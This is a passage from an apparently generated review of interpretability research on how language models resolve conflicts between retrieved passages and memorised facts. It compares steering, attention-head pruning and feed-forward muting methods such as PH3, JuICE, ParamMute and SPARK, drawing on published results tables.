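| Colours | Colours | Colours | 73.6% |
| Materials | Colours | Colours | 21.4% |

(The 73.6% comes from a separate run from the 68% above.)

The colour direction had little effect on materials, barely more than the strongest control at 4.3%. The material direction kept more of its effect on colours, but less than a third of the native direction's effect. Yet values from colour prompts worked well on materials when inserted along the material direction. They reached 68.4%, compared with 57.4% for native values, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference isn't reliable.

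The direction determines which part of the vector the experimenter changes, and the value determines how high or low to set it. A "high authority" value taken from a prompt about grass can work in a prompt about a table, but the experimenter must first learn where prompts about materials carry that value.

Because the values are single numbers, their transfer shows only that high and low authority have similar values in the two tasks. When Shih and colleagues replaced the individual colour values with one average for high authority and one for low at each layer, the closure was 70.2%. Rescaling the colour values to suit materials didn't help, since unscaled values closed 76.3%. A control that broke the link with authority closed only 7.7%, so it did matter that the values were high or low in the right places.

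The change of task may not fully explain why the direction transferred poorly. Shih and colleagues point out that they estimated the two directions from different prompts, which could account for part of the difference.

### Readable in a new task but with little effect there

A direction can separate two kinds of prompt perfectly even if changing the activations along it doesn't affect the answer. Suppose authoritative wording consistently moves the residual stream 1 unit along direction A and 3 units along a perpendicular direction B, but later layers respond only to B. A classifier that uses A can identify every authoritative prompt, but exchanging values along A between prompts leaves B unchanged, so the answer stays the same.

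Shih and colleagues found a case like this with facts about states and countries. A direction learned on one set identified authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. Authoritative wording raised the share of answers following the claim by 45 points for countries and 49 for states. But swapping values along the direction learned on the other set changed that share by at most 1.4 points for countries and 3.8 for states at any of the model's 28 layers.

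Adding redundant sentences to the prompts shrank the effect of authoritative wording to 12 and 6.5 points, but the direction still identified authority almost perfectly. The model's activations can therefore encode how authoritative a claim is even when this barely affects its answer.

Another possible reason for the exchange's tiny effect is that the tests on states and countries changed only one layer at a time. Later layers might have restored the original value, much as they compensate for a missing head. The tests on colours and materials changed eight layers, and a single exchange had a smaller effect on colours too. Shih and colleagues leave repeated exchanges on states and countries for future work.

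*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for tool use by Llama 3.1 70B. A direction trained to distinguish two states of the model did so perfectly, but steering with it left average tool use at 1.24. Steering with the difference between the averages for the two states, scaled to the same length, reduced it to 0.24. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that some vectors made models perform a task more than 90% of the time but produced incoherent words when read through the vocabulary matrix.

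### A direction that works across datasets

Only a month after Shih and colleagues, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, reported a single direction that generalises across knowledge conflicts. They compared each question alone with the same question after a passage stating a false answer, and averaged the vectors at the last token of each prompt. The direction v is the average without a passage minus the average with one. They applied it at the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions:

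h′ = h + α v

A positive α should favour memory, and a negative α the passage.

Lou and colleagues learned the direction on NQ-Swap, where steering towards the passage raised the share of answers matching it from 49.4% to 55.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.7% to 56.0% in Qwen3 8B. JuICE reached 54.5% and 48.4% in the same tests. Lou and colleagues then tested the same direction and α on four other datasets, including ParaConflict, the prompts that Li and colleagues wrote for JuICE. The table shows the percentage of answers matching the passage before and after steering.

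| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | 27.0 → 34.1 | 22.6 → 33.7 | 25.6 → 43.0 |
| ParaConflict | 81.4 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 96.5 | 70.4 → 92.8 |
| CounterFact | 60.0 → 60.7 | 67.1 → 72.7 | 48.1 → 73.3 |
| MemoTrap | 30.0 → 53.3 | 5.3 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 20.2 |

Every score rose, by between 0.7 and 25.2 points. Steering towards memory also worked on every dataset, with the largest effect on ParaConflict in Llama, where the share of memorised answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9%.

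Lou and colleagues also applied the NQ-Swap direction to seven benchmarks for retrieval, long conversations and following rules. All 28 scores across the four models rose. Llama and Gemma gained most on RGB, rising from 62 to 82 and from 71 to 88 respectively. But RGB has only 100 questions, and an answer counts as correct if it matches a deliberately false passage, such as one saying that Dominic Thiem won Wimbledon in 2013. On CRAG, which uses real web results, the four models gained only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

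In the paper's example answers from RGB, the model switches from its memorised answer to the passage's at positive values of α, although positive values should have the opposite effect. The sign convention may have changed between experiments, but the paper doesn't explain the inconsistency.

There is also some doubt about what the direction represents, because only one of the two prompts has a passage. Lou and colleagues checked this by learning two more directions, one from passages that agreed with the model's memory and one from irrelevant passages. All three directions were very similar, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.90. The table gives the results for two datasets in Llama 3.1 8B.

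| Direction learned from | ParaConflict: memorised | ParaConflict: passage | MacNoise: memorised | MacNoise: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.9 | 81.7 | 46.2 | 27.4 |
| Conflicting passages | 86.5 | 96.5 | 73.5 | 44.5 |
| Agreeing passages | 72.6 | 84.4 | 67.1 | 31.2 |
| Irrelevant passages | 74.0 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 34.0 |

Learning the direction from irrelevant passages was enough to produce about 82% of the gain in memorised answers on ParaConflict and 58% on MacNoise. Much of the steering's effect may therefore come from making the model act as if there were no passage. Learning from conflicts helped more when steering towards the passage, so the direction seems to reflect both the presence of a passage and something specific to conflict.

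Steering towards the passage also lowered Llama's accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7% on questions that had no conflicting passage and that it had previously answered correctly.

### Whether the two studies disagree

The measurements are compatible because the studies used different directions and interventions. Shih and colleagues looked for a direction that represents a claim's authority and tested whether values in the range that occurs naturally along it explain the model's choice. Lou and colleagues looked for the difference a conflicting passage makes to the activations and chose the strength that steered best. To make Llama favour the passage, they added one to two times that difference, on top of the effect the passage already had.

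A large steering vector can work even if its direction only partly matches the one that matters in the new task. If a vector from another task has a tenth of the effect of one derived from the new task, making it several times larger will recover a good part of that effect, as long as its other components do no harm. Shih and colleagues tested enlarged vectors only on colours, where the vectors also worked across several ways of expressing authority. NQ-Swap also covers many kinds of question, so a direction averaged over it should be less task-specific than one averaged over statements about colours.

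The studies conflict on how far successful steering counts as an explanation. Lou and colleagues suggest that different families of task may share an underlying direction for taking in outside information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets a higher standard. Under that standard, a vector that reliably shifts behaviour is a way to control the model, and further evidence must show that the model itself computes with it. Lou and colleagues provide part of that evidence by showing transfer to new data, but they did not exchange natural values as Shih and colleagues did. Exchanging values along the NQ-Swap direction in conflict prompts from another dataset would directly compare the two.

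*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an even stricter test. The researchers trained models to write out each state of a system with known rules, then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the visible text. The models applied the next rule to the changed state. Pushing them towards a particular output wouldn't have this effect. A similar test for retrieved passages would ask a question that uses the disputed fact as an intermediate step. The two-step questions in Minder and colleagues' work come close to this.

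### From short answers to code

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested a more distant transfer, from factual questions to programming. They told Llama 3 models that a Python function or operator they would normally use no longer existed or had been replaced by another function. They then tested whether a classifier trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners could distinguish code that followed the prompt from code the model would normally write. Its accuracy was close to the chance level of 50% at most layers, but peaked at 80.65% in the 8B model.

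Steering with a direction learned from the questions changed whether the answer followed the model's habits or the prompt in 12.6% of cases in the 8B model and in about 3% in the two smaller ones. In the 8B model, it restored the model's habits in 25.0% of attempts but made the model follow the prompt, as a programmer with a new library version would need, in only 9.2%. Some of the code in that 9.2% may not work, since any code that avoided the removed function counted as a success.

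The low figures don't show that the direction is specific to questions, since directions learned on code did about as badly in the 8B model. Those changed the source in 13.8% of cases on one set of programming problems and 8.4% on the other. The method may be weak, because Bae and colleagues kept only the part of the average difference that lay along their classifier's direction, and in the tool-use study a classifier's direction steered much less effectively than the full difference.

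## Where the methods agree and differ about what suppression changes

The six methods change different parts of the network, and most first search for the parts responsible for the memorised answer. For steering, the table uses the version Lou and colleagues tested. The last column follows from how each method works, not from measured running times.

| Method | Part it changes | How it finds that part | Operation | Training | Extra cost per answer |
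|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH3 | Usually 3% to 5% of attention heads | Path patching, one head at a time | Sets the heads' output to zero | None | None |
| JuICE | 10 or 20 attention heads | Scaling one head at a time on four examples | Adds scaled copies of the heads' outputs from a first run | None | A second run on the full prompt |
| AARF | Attention heads and feed-forward layers | Correlation with labelled hallucinations | Strengthens the heads and weakens the layers when a token's score is too high | None | Scoring every token |
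| ParamMute | Eight feed-forward layers | Difference in the share of active neurons | Sets the layers' output to zero | Fine-tuning after muting | None |
| SPARK | All feed-forward layers | No search | Multiplies each layer's output by a number between 0 and 2 | Reinforcement learning of the gates only | One small gate per layer for each token |
| Steering | Residual stream at one layer | Difference between average activations with and without a passage | Adds a vector | None | One vector addition per token |

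### Attention heads or late feed-forward layers

The main disagreement is about the late feed-forward layers. Jin and colleagues found that removing them from GPT-2 XL hardly changed the answer, and that attention heads in the upper half of the network extracted it. Huang and colleagues point to roughly the same depth, 60% to 85% of the way through the model, but blame the feed-forward layers there.

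Huang and colleagues also switched off other blocks in Llama 3 8B, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Blocks switched off | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| The eight chosen feed-forward blocks | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Attention blocks in the same layers | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Both kinds of block in those layers | 62.52 | 6.03 |
| Feed-forward blocks in the bottom layers | 62.29 | 7.15 |

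Switching off feed-forward blocks at the bottom of the network lowers context recall by about seven points, while switching off the chosen later ones does not lower it. Jin and colleagues' knockouts also found early feed-forward layers essential and late ones dispensable. The disagreement is therefore only about what the late layers contribute to memorised answers. Muting the late feed-forward layers lowers memory recall by 0.83 points, compared with 0.20 for the attention blocks. This favours the feed-forward account, but the difference is only about six answers in 1,000.

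The choice of models explains little of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern of neuron activity in Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. Attention heads matter in recent models too. JuICE works through heads in Llama 3, and Pham and colleagues found that changing selected heads altered more answers than changing whole attention layers in all four of their models, including Qwen3-4B. However, neither Jin's group nor Huang's ran the other's test on its own model.

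The task may explain more. Jin and colleagues asked the model for a capital city after a one-sentence statement. ParamMute's benchmark includes HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Late feed-forward layers might help recall a second fact once the heads have brought in the first. Sun and colleagues' results fit this idea, because removing one middle or late feed-forward block from Llama 2 7B made it favour memory less on question-answering datasets. But none of these studies ran the same knockouts on both kinds of task in one model.

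The measurements also differ. Huang and colleagues counted active neurons only in feed-forward layers, so they could not have detected a role for attention heads. Jin and colleagues tested both components, but they removed only about five of 48 layers at a time, and only at one part of the prompt, such as the last token. ParamMute switches off a quarter of the feed-forward layers at every token, which leaves less of the network to compensate. A block that has no effect at the last token may also matter at the country's name.

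Finally, ParamMute trains the model after muting it, and this training could lead other blocks to take over what the muted ones did. But the training didn't create the effect on memory, because memory recall and the memorisation ratio both fell when Huang and colleagues turned down the chosen layers in the original model, without any fine-tuning. They don't report the same test for attention blocks. A fair comparison would switch off each kind of block in the same model, before any fine-tuning, and ask the same questions.

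### When the passage overrides memory

The two accounts may describe different steps of one process. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied models that accept text and images. They wrote 37,970 conflicts about celebrities, buildings and artworks. In each one, a text passage states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and the question refers to the subject either by name or with a picture. They used only subjects the model recognised and facts it knew.

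Pictures often made the models answer from memory. Gemma 3 12B gave the memorised country for 2% of buildings identified by name and 83% of those shown in a photograph. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the memorised artist for 4% of artworks identified by name and 52% of those shown in a picture. Most models showed little or no gap for celebrities' birth years, and Gemma 3 27B showed little gap on any type of question.

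Paraselli and colleagues then looked for the cause in three smaller models:

1. They removed feed-forward blocks, five layers at a time, at the tokens for the subject. With pictures, removing early to middle blocks moved the model strongly towards the passage's answer. With names, it had much less effect.
2. They stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the passage. With names, the memorised answer became much more likely. Most of this shift disappeared when they put back the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. With pictures, blocking attention made little difference.
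3. They copied the vectors for the picture from a late layer into the first layer, which gave the model more layers in which to identify the subject. Memorised answers became much rarer, in some cases nearly as rare as with names.

In the second experiment, which links the two accounts most directly, feed-forward layers supply the memorised answer and attention determines whether they do. When the subject is named, attention to the passage changes the answer largely by changing what later feed-forward layers write. If a picture shows the subject instead, the model takes longer to identify it and connects it to the passage too late to stop those layers from recalling the fact.

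The feed-forward layers that mattered here were mostly earlier than the ones ParamMute chose, so this result doesn't support that choice. It fits better with Jin and colleagues' account, in which early layers build up information about the subject and later heads extract it. Paraselli and colleagues traced the process mainly on the three question types with the largest gaps, so it may not explain conflicts in general.

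### Whether suppression removes the fact

Suppression could remove a fact from the model or only stop the model from expressing it. Most of the methods clearly only stop the model from expressing it, because PH3, JuICE, AARF and steering leave the weights unchanged and SPARK adds gates to a frozen model. ParamMute does train the model, but a layer multiplied by zero has no influence on the training loss, so training can't change what that layer holds.

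Huang and colleagues tested the effect of turning the muted layers back on. They trained the model with λ = 0, then tested it at three values of λ on tasks with no retrieved passage.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ParamMute, λ = 0 | ParamMute, λ = 0.5 | ParamMute, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.1 | 9.9 | 54.4 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| CoQA | 50.9 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |

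Nearly all of the model's lost performance came back at λ = 1, so muting had blocked these abilities without destroying them. Huang and colleagues take the drop at λ = 0 as evidence that the method suppresses memorised knowledge. But about nine-tenths of the total drop comes from GSM8K's maths problems. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, barely changed, although it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Muting seems to have hurt step-by-step calculation far more than recall of facts.

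A better test would use the conflict questions themselves. If the old wrong answer returns when researchers turn the layers back on and remove the passage, muting the layers only stopped the model from giving that answer. Researchers could also leave the layers off and reword the question, or ask a longer one that depends on the fact. If the fact still affects the answer, suppression has blocked only one way of retrieving it. They could also retrain the model. If it relearns the old answer much faster than it learns a new one, it has probably kept some trace of the old one. For PH3, a simple first step would be to ask the pruned model for the capital of France without any false statement in the prompt.

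ParamMute's remaining errors suggest that such other routes exist. Huang and colleagues took the 11 errors that were memorised answers and asked each question five more times. For eight of these questions, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so it could still recall those answers confidently with eight feed-forward layers off. Deleting the layers permanently, as PIP-KAG did, would not remove these routes either.

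### How later layers compensate

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed. *The Hydra Effect* measured this on factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model. When a middle attention layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the answer had lost. A test that removes only that layer would therefore show less than a third of its usual contribution.

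Part of the repair came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the attention layer was removed. Removing a late feed-forward layer may therefore take away both support for a memorised answer and the reduction in its score. If these two effects roughly cancel, the layer will seem unimportant, which could be one reason Jin and colleagues saw so little effect.

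*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or feed-forward layer can compensate. Normalisation can explain some of this, because removing a head's output can shrink the final vector, and the normalisation step then scales up what remains.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show that backup heads in GPT-2 small can hide much of the effect of removing the main heads. The model has to finish "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three main heads changes the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

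To find such backups, Gong and colleagues test every other head twice:

score = effect of removing the head without the main heads − effect of removing it with the main heads present

The score identified the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely inactive backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one until the main heads are removed.

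They describe the backups as dormant parts that become active, a picture that Ahmad and colleagues dispute. In their account, a later part's contribution changes in a straight line with the strength d of the signal from the part under test:

contribution = own + γ · d

At d = 1 the signal is intact, and at d = 0 it is gone. Suppose a later part has an own value of 0.6 and a γ of −0.6 (invented numbers). It contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.3 with half the signal and 0.6 with none. It looks dormant in the intact model only because its support for the answer and its opposition cancel out. By contrast, a backup that switched on would stay at 0 until the signal fell below some level.

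Ahmad and colleagues fitted such lines at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two others. The typical error was 9% of a part's range. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the original signal. Some of the backups that Gong and colleagues call dormant may therefore have been in balance. Testing one component at a time will miss them whether they are dormant or in balance.

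PH3 and JuICE both choose heads this way. Scoring the remaining heads again after removing the first batch would reveal some of the backups they miss. SPARK is less exposed to this problem because it trains all its gates together, so each one adjusts to the others' changes.

Similarly, in the ParamMute results, muting only one kind of block in the chosen layers lowers context recall little or not at all, but muting both kinds lowers it by 6.95 points. Each kind seems able to compensate for the loss of the other, although the training after muting may have created some of that ability.

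### Whether finding a fact shows where to intervene

Even a perfect search for the parts behind a memorised answer might not identify the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the outputs of its layers.
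2. Add random noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Put back the saved outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They then used ROME, a method that edits one feed-forward layer to make the model give a new, false answer. This tested whether edits work best where tracing restores the most probability, as they should if tracing finds the right place to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

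ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also tried other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to suppression. Tracing was related to success for only one goal, making the model give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. Even for that goal, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

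In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used two benchmarks to test methods for locating memorised data. In the first, they wrote new information into a small, known set of weights and tested whether the methods could find it. In the second, they used data that models had already memorised. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises the results as showing that the methods can find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but that removing those neurons often affects other memorised texts too.

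Work from 2026 is more encouraging, but no search method is reliable everywhere. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers identified by tracing with the layers where editing worked best. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, because editing Dream worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated.

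*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit's success depends heavily on which layer is edited and very little on where the individual fact is located. In *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), choosing layers by tracing the influence of attention and feed-forward blocks led to more consistent steering than always changing the last layer. But the best ranges were very broad, such as layers 15 to 40 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL. Ranges this broad rule out some layers but give little information about where a fact is.

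In other tests, localisation improved some results but worsened others. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers selected by tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. Editing the traced layers raised one measure of how well edits generalised from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the matching measure of how well they preserved other knowledge from 19.8 to 17.4. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested a similar idea on AI agents that make mistakes. In Qwen, training only the layers linked to the mistakes used 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million and did less damage to good behaviour, but corrected the mistakes slightly less well. Results varied across the five model families tested.

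A control can work without a correct account of where the model stores a fact. In the invented France example, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 0.5, so any change that adds more than 0.5 to "Rome" flips the answer, wherever in the network it happens. This is why edits can succeed at layers where tracing finds little of the fact, and steering relies on it too.

This defence is weaker for pure suppression, because turning down a component can only change the effects that component already has, while an edit can write a new answer at almost any layer. If a layer does nothing to promote "Paris", directly or through later layers, muting it won't make "Paris" less likely. Location should therefore matter more for PH3 and ParamMute than for steering, and ParamMute did worse when it muted random layers.

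SPARK skips the search and trains a gate on every feed-forward layer, a choice for which Li and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues. They also trained a version whose gates had the same strength for every input. In Qwen3 1.7B, this version's average F1 on HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA was 60.2, compared with 59.9 for the unmodified model and 69.1 for full SPARK. In Qwen3 8B, the fixed-strength version and the unmodified model both scored 78.3, and full SPARK scored 79.2. Since fixed strengths gained almost nothing, SPARK's gains depend on adjusting the layers to the input. However, adjustable gates rewarded only for the answer format already reached 65.2 in the 1.7B model.

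An account of what layers store still helps predict side effects. Muting ParamMute's eight layers cut the model's score on school mathematics from about 64 to 10, which would be unexpected if those layers mainly stored facts.

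## How well suppression carries over to other facts, conflicts and tasks

Researchers use a narrow set of prompts, such as questions about capitals, to choose which components to suppress. Suppression would have little practical use if they had to search again for every new kind of fact.

### From capitals to other facts about places

Jin and colleagues scored PH3's heads using only questions about capitals, then removed the same heads for questions about a place's official language, the country a city is in and the continent a country is on. They also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the one-sentence false statements about capitals as documents. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false context, averaged over the eight models.

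| Test | No intervention | Prompt | Contrastive decoding | PH3 | PH3 and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one sentence | 50.3 | 85.3 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 98.4 |
| Capitals, document | 39.6 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 69.2 | 80.6 |
| Official languages | 72.7 | 84.9 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| Countries | 62.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 95.6 |
| Continents | 71.5 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 79.5 | 92.8 |

(The prompt's average for continents is slightly uncertain, because the two percentages printed for Pythia-6.9B add up to more than 100.)

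PH3 raised the average in every test, so removing these heads affects more than capitals. The gain was 38.5 points on capitals, 25.1 on countries, 13.9 on languages and 8.0 on continents. The models already followed the context more often on the last three, which left less room for improvement, but PH3 also closed a smaller share of the gap to a perfect score. It closed 77% of that gap on capitals, 67% on countries, 51% on languages and 28% on continents.

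Contrastive decoding, which needs no search for attention heads, did better than PH3 on all three new kinds of fact. PH3 did better on documents in six of the eight models. Its most striking result was in LLaMA2-7B, which followed 4.0% of the false documents without an intervention, 2.2% with a prompt and 73.4% with PH3.

Some failures also don't show in the averages. On questions about continents, PH3 cut the share of OPT-1.3B's answers that followed the context from 80.8% to 44.1%. Memorised answers fell too, from 19.2% to 1.6%, so more than half of the answers matched neither source. The memorisation ratio would still improve, from 19.2% to 3.5%. In Pythia-12B, PH3 slightly reduced how often the model followed documents, from 35.4% to 33.3%.

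The version of PH3 that favours memory removes a different set of heads, and it also worked less well on facts other than capitals. It raised the average share of memorised answers from 50% to 94% on capitals, compared with 27% to 71% on languages, 37% to 55% on countries and 28% to 55% on continents.

Jin and colleagues conclude that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads. Their tests can't establish that, because all four kinds of question are about places. The heads PH3 finds could be specialised for geography, like the memory head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b.

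### Facts about authors, athletes and companies

In their work on JuICE, Li and colleagues tested PH3 on facts that aren't about places. They chose its attention heads using 200 examples about capitals, then tried to make the model give the correct memorised answer despite false information in the prompt. The table shows how often this worked and, for comparison, how often the unmodified model answered correctly when the prompt contained no false information.

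| Kind of fact | Gemma: no conflict, unmodified | Gemma: substitution, PH3 | Gemma: coherent, PH3 | LLaMA2: no conflict, unmodified | LLaMA2: substitution, PH3 | LLaMA2: coherent, PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 94.1 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 90.2 |
| Official languages | 96.9 | 72.8 | 82.7 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 84.0 |
| Athletes' sports | 93.4 | 71.6 | 33.3 | 90.4 | 87.4 | 37.5 |
| Company founders | 47.0 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 32.6 |
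| Company headquarters | 64.2 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 12.1 |
| Book authors | 73.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 81.4 | 92.0 | 70.9 |

Li and colleagues say that PH3's heads carry over to closely related facts, such as official languages, but not to company headquarters. That fairly describes Gemma, which, with PH3, gave the right author in only 4.8% of substitution conflicts and none of the coherent ones.

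In LLaMA2, PH3 restored the right headquarters in 74.0% of cases under substitution conflicts, almost as often as the unmodified model gave it when the prompt contained no false statement. PH3 also worked on coherent conflicts about capitals. It failed mainly when the kind of fact and the kind of conflict both changed, as with headquarters under coherent conflicts (12.1%). LLaMA3 showed the same pattern, with 55.3% on headquarters under substitution conflicts and 9.4% under coherent ones. This may be partly because some heads change role between the two kinds of conflict.

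Results also varied among the other three models. In OLMo, PH3 worked fairly well on authors (70.5%) and headquarters (53.9%), even under coherent conflicts. In Phi-2, PH3 never restored the memorised answer under coherent conflicts, including for capitals, so there was no effect to carry over.

Heads chosen on capitals can still work for other facts. JuICE also chose its heads on capitals, yet it restored the right headquarters in 73.6% of LLaMA2's coherent conflicts and the right author in 68.0% of Gemma's. In LLaMA2, the single-run version of JuICE reached 64.0% on headquarters, so most of JuICE's advantage over PH3 there came from which heads it changed and how it scaled them. In Gemma, the single-run version reached only 2.9% on authors, so nearly all of JuICE's success there came from the second run.

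The pruning was meant to strengthen memory, but the retest also showed that it made Gemma worse at recalling facts when the prompt contained no false information. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3% on authors, from 64.2% to 44.3% on headquarters and from 94.1% to 84.3% on capitals. The other models changed much less, with average accuracy falling by 1.9 points in LLaMA2 and rising by 2.0 in LLaMA3.

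These results are for making the model answer from memory instead of following the passage. PH3 removes different heads for each aim, so the retest can't show whether removing heads to favour the passage also works only on some facts. It does show that PH3 can select heads whose removal works well on capitals but poorly on authors, with results that vary between models.

### From proverbs to retrieved passages

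For passage-following, Li and colleagues used altered proverbs to choose the heads, then tested them on four other tasks. Across the six models, PH3 raised the share of correct answers by an average of 23.5 points on proverb endings and between 6.5 and 9.3 points on each of the other tasks, so roughly a third of the benefit carried over. The share was similar for JuICE, which gained 38.6 points on proverb endings and 13.3 on NQ-Swap.

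On NQ-Swap, the closest of these tests to retrieval, PH3's effect ranged from a gain of 23.7 points in LLaMA2 to a loss of 0.2 points in Phi-2. The gain in LLaMA2 fell to 0.8 points when PH3 chose heads from four examples instead of 200.

Any gain on NQ-Swap suggests that the removed heads affect how strongly the model copies from its prompt in general, rather than storing proverbs. Knowing how a proverb usually ends has nothing to do with the facts in these questions, so removing stored proverbs wouldn't help the model follow a passage about those facts.

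### ParamMute on false passages

Huang and colleagues tested ParamMute outside its own benchmark on all three parts of ConFiQA, each with 6,000 questions and passages containing false facts. The first part has simple questions, the second requires several steps of reasoning, and the third contains several conflicts at once. The table gives the average across the three parts.

| Method | Context recall | Memory recall | Memorisation ratio |
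|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model with the passage | 15.2 | 25.7 | 62.8% |
| COIECD | 60.7 | 14.0 | 18.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.1 | 9.3 | 12.2% |
| KAFT | 71.0 | 9.7 | 12.1% |
| C-DPO | 66.3 | 9.6 | 12.7% |
| DDR | 67.5 | 10.2 | 13.1% |
| ParamMute | 69.8 | 8.6 | 11.0% |

ParamMute's reported gain in context recall on ConFiQA is 54.63 points. Ordinary fine-tuning gains 51.9 points without muting anything, and COIECD gains 45.5 without any training. ParamMute's baseline is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the unmodified model a context recall of 22.5, which would reduce the gain to 47.3 points.

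Huang and colleagues conclude that ParamMute outperforms the fine-tuned methods, but KAFT has higher context recall on all three parts of ConFiQA. KAFT's training includes passages with altered facts, so ConFiQA is closer to its training data. ParamMute gives fewer memorised answers than KAFT on all three parts. Its advantage on Huang and colleagues' own benchmark is also more in avoiding memorised answers than in following the passage.

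That advantage shrinks on harder questions, where memorised answers are more common. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ParamMute lowers memory recall from 5.0% to 3.7% on simple questions, from 13.5% to 12.8% on questions with several steps, and from 9.5% to 9.3% on those with several conflicts.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of muting, because the ConFiQA results don't include the version of ParamMute trained with all its layers on. More direct evidence comes from a test without training, in which Huang and colleagues turned down the eight layers in the original model. Memory recall and the memorisation ratio fell on ConFiQA as well as on their own benchmark, so the effect of these layers on memorised answers isn't limited to the questions used to choose them.

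The ratio can fall even when context recall also falls, so the lower ratio doesn't prove their claim that the model uses the passage as well as before.

The results on FaithEval, where passages support unusual answers, are more favourable to ParamMute. It raised Llama 3 8B's score from 63.6 to 67.4, while KAFT raised it to 65.2 and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 63.2. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 55.9 to 62.7, compared with 59.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. Some benefit beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning carried over to this benchmark, but it could come from ParamMute's preference objective rather than the muting.

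### Adding irrelevant passages

Real retrievers return a mixture of useful and useless passages, so Huang and colleagues gave the model the correct passage and the two top-ranked retrieved passages, in random order. ParamMute averaged 71.1% context recall and 6.3% memory recall on the six datasets, compared with 68.7% and 7.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its lead in context recall was 2.4 points, slightly larger than the 1.75 points in the main tests.

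This is weak evidence that the method carries over, because the models also trained on passages mixed in the same way and the correct passage was always present. The results show that ParamMute still works after retraining for noisier prompts, but they don't show how a model trained on clean passages would perform on noisy ones, or what happens when the retriever finds nothing useful.

### SPARK on false passages

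SPARK's main tests come from the same collection of datasets as its training questions, so ConFiQA is a better test of whether the gates carry over. SPARK's developers, Li and colleagues, counted only exact matches with the passage's answer. The table shows their results averaged over ConFiQA's three parts.

| Version | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model with the passage | 8.2 | 22.3 |
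| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| SPARK | 11.7 | 26.7 |

SPARK raises the score by 3.5 points in the small model and 4.3 in the large one. In the large model, ordinary fine-tuning halves the score, and Knowledgeable-R1 also lowers it.

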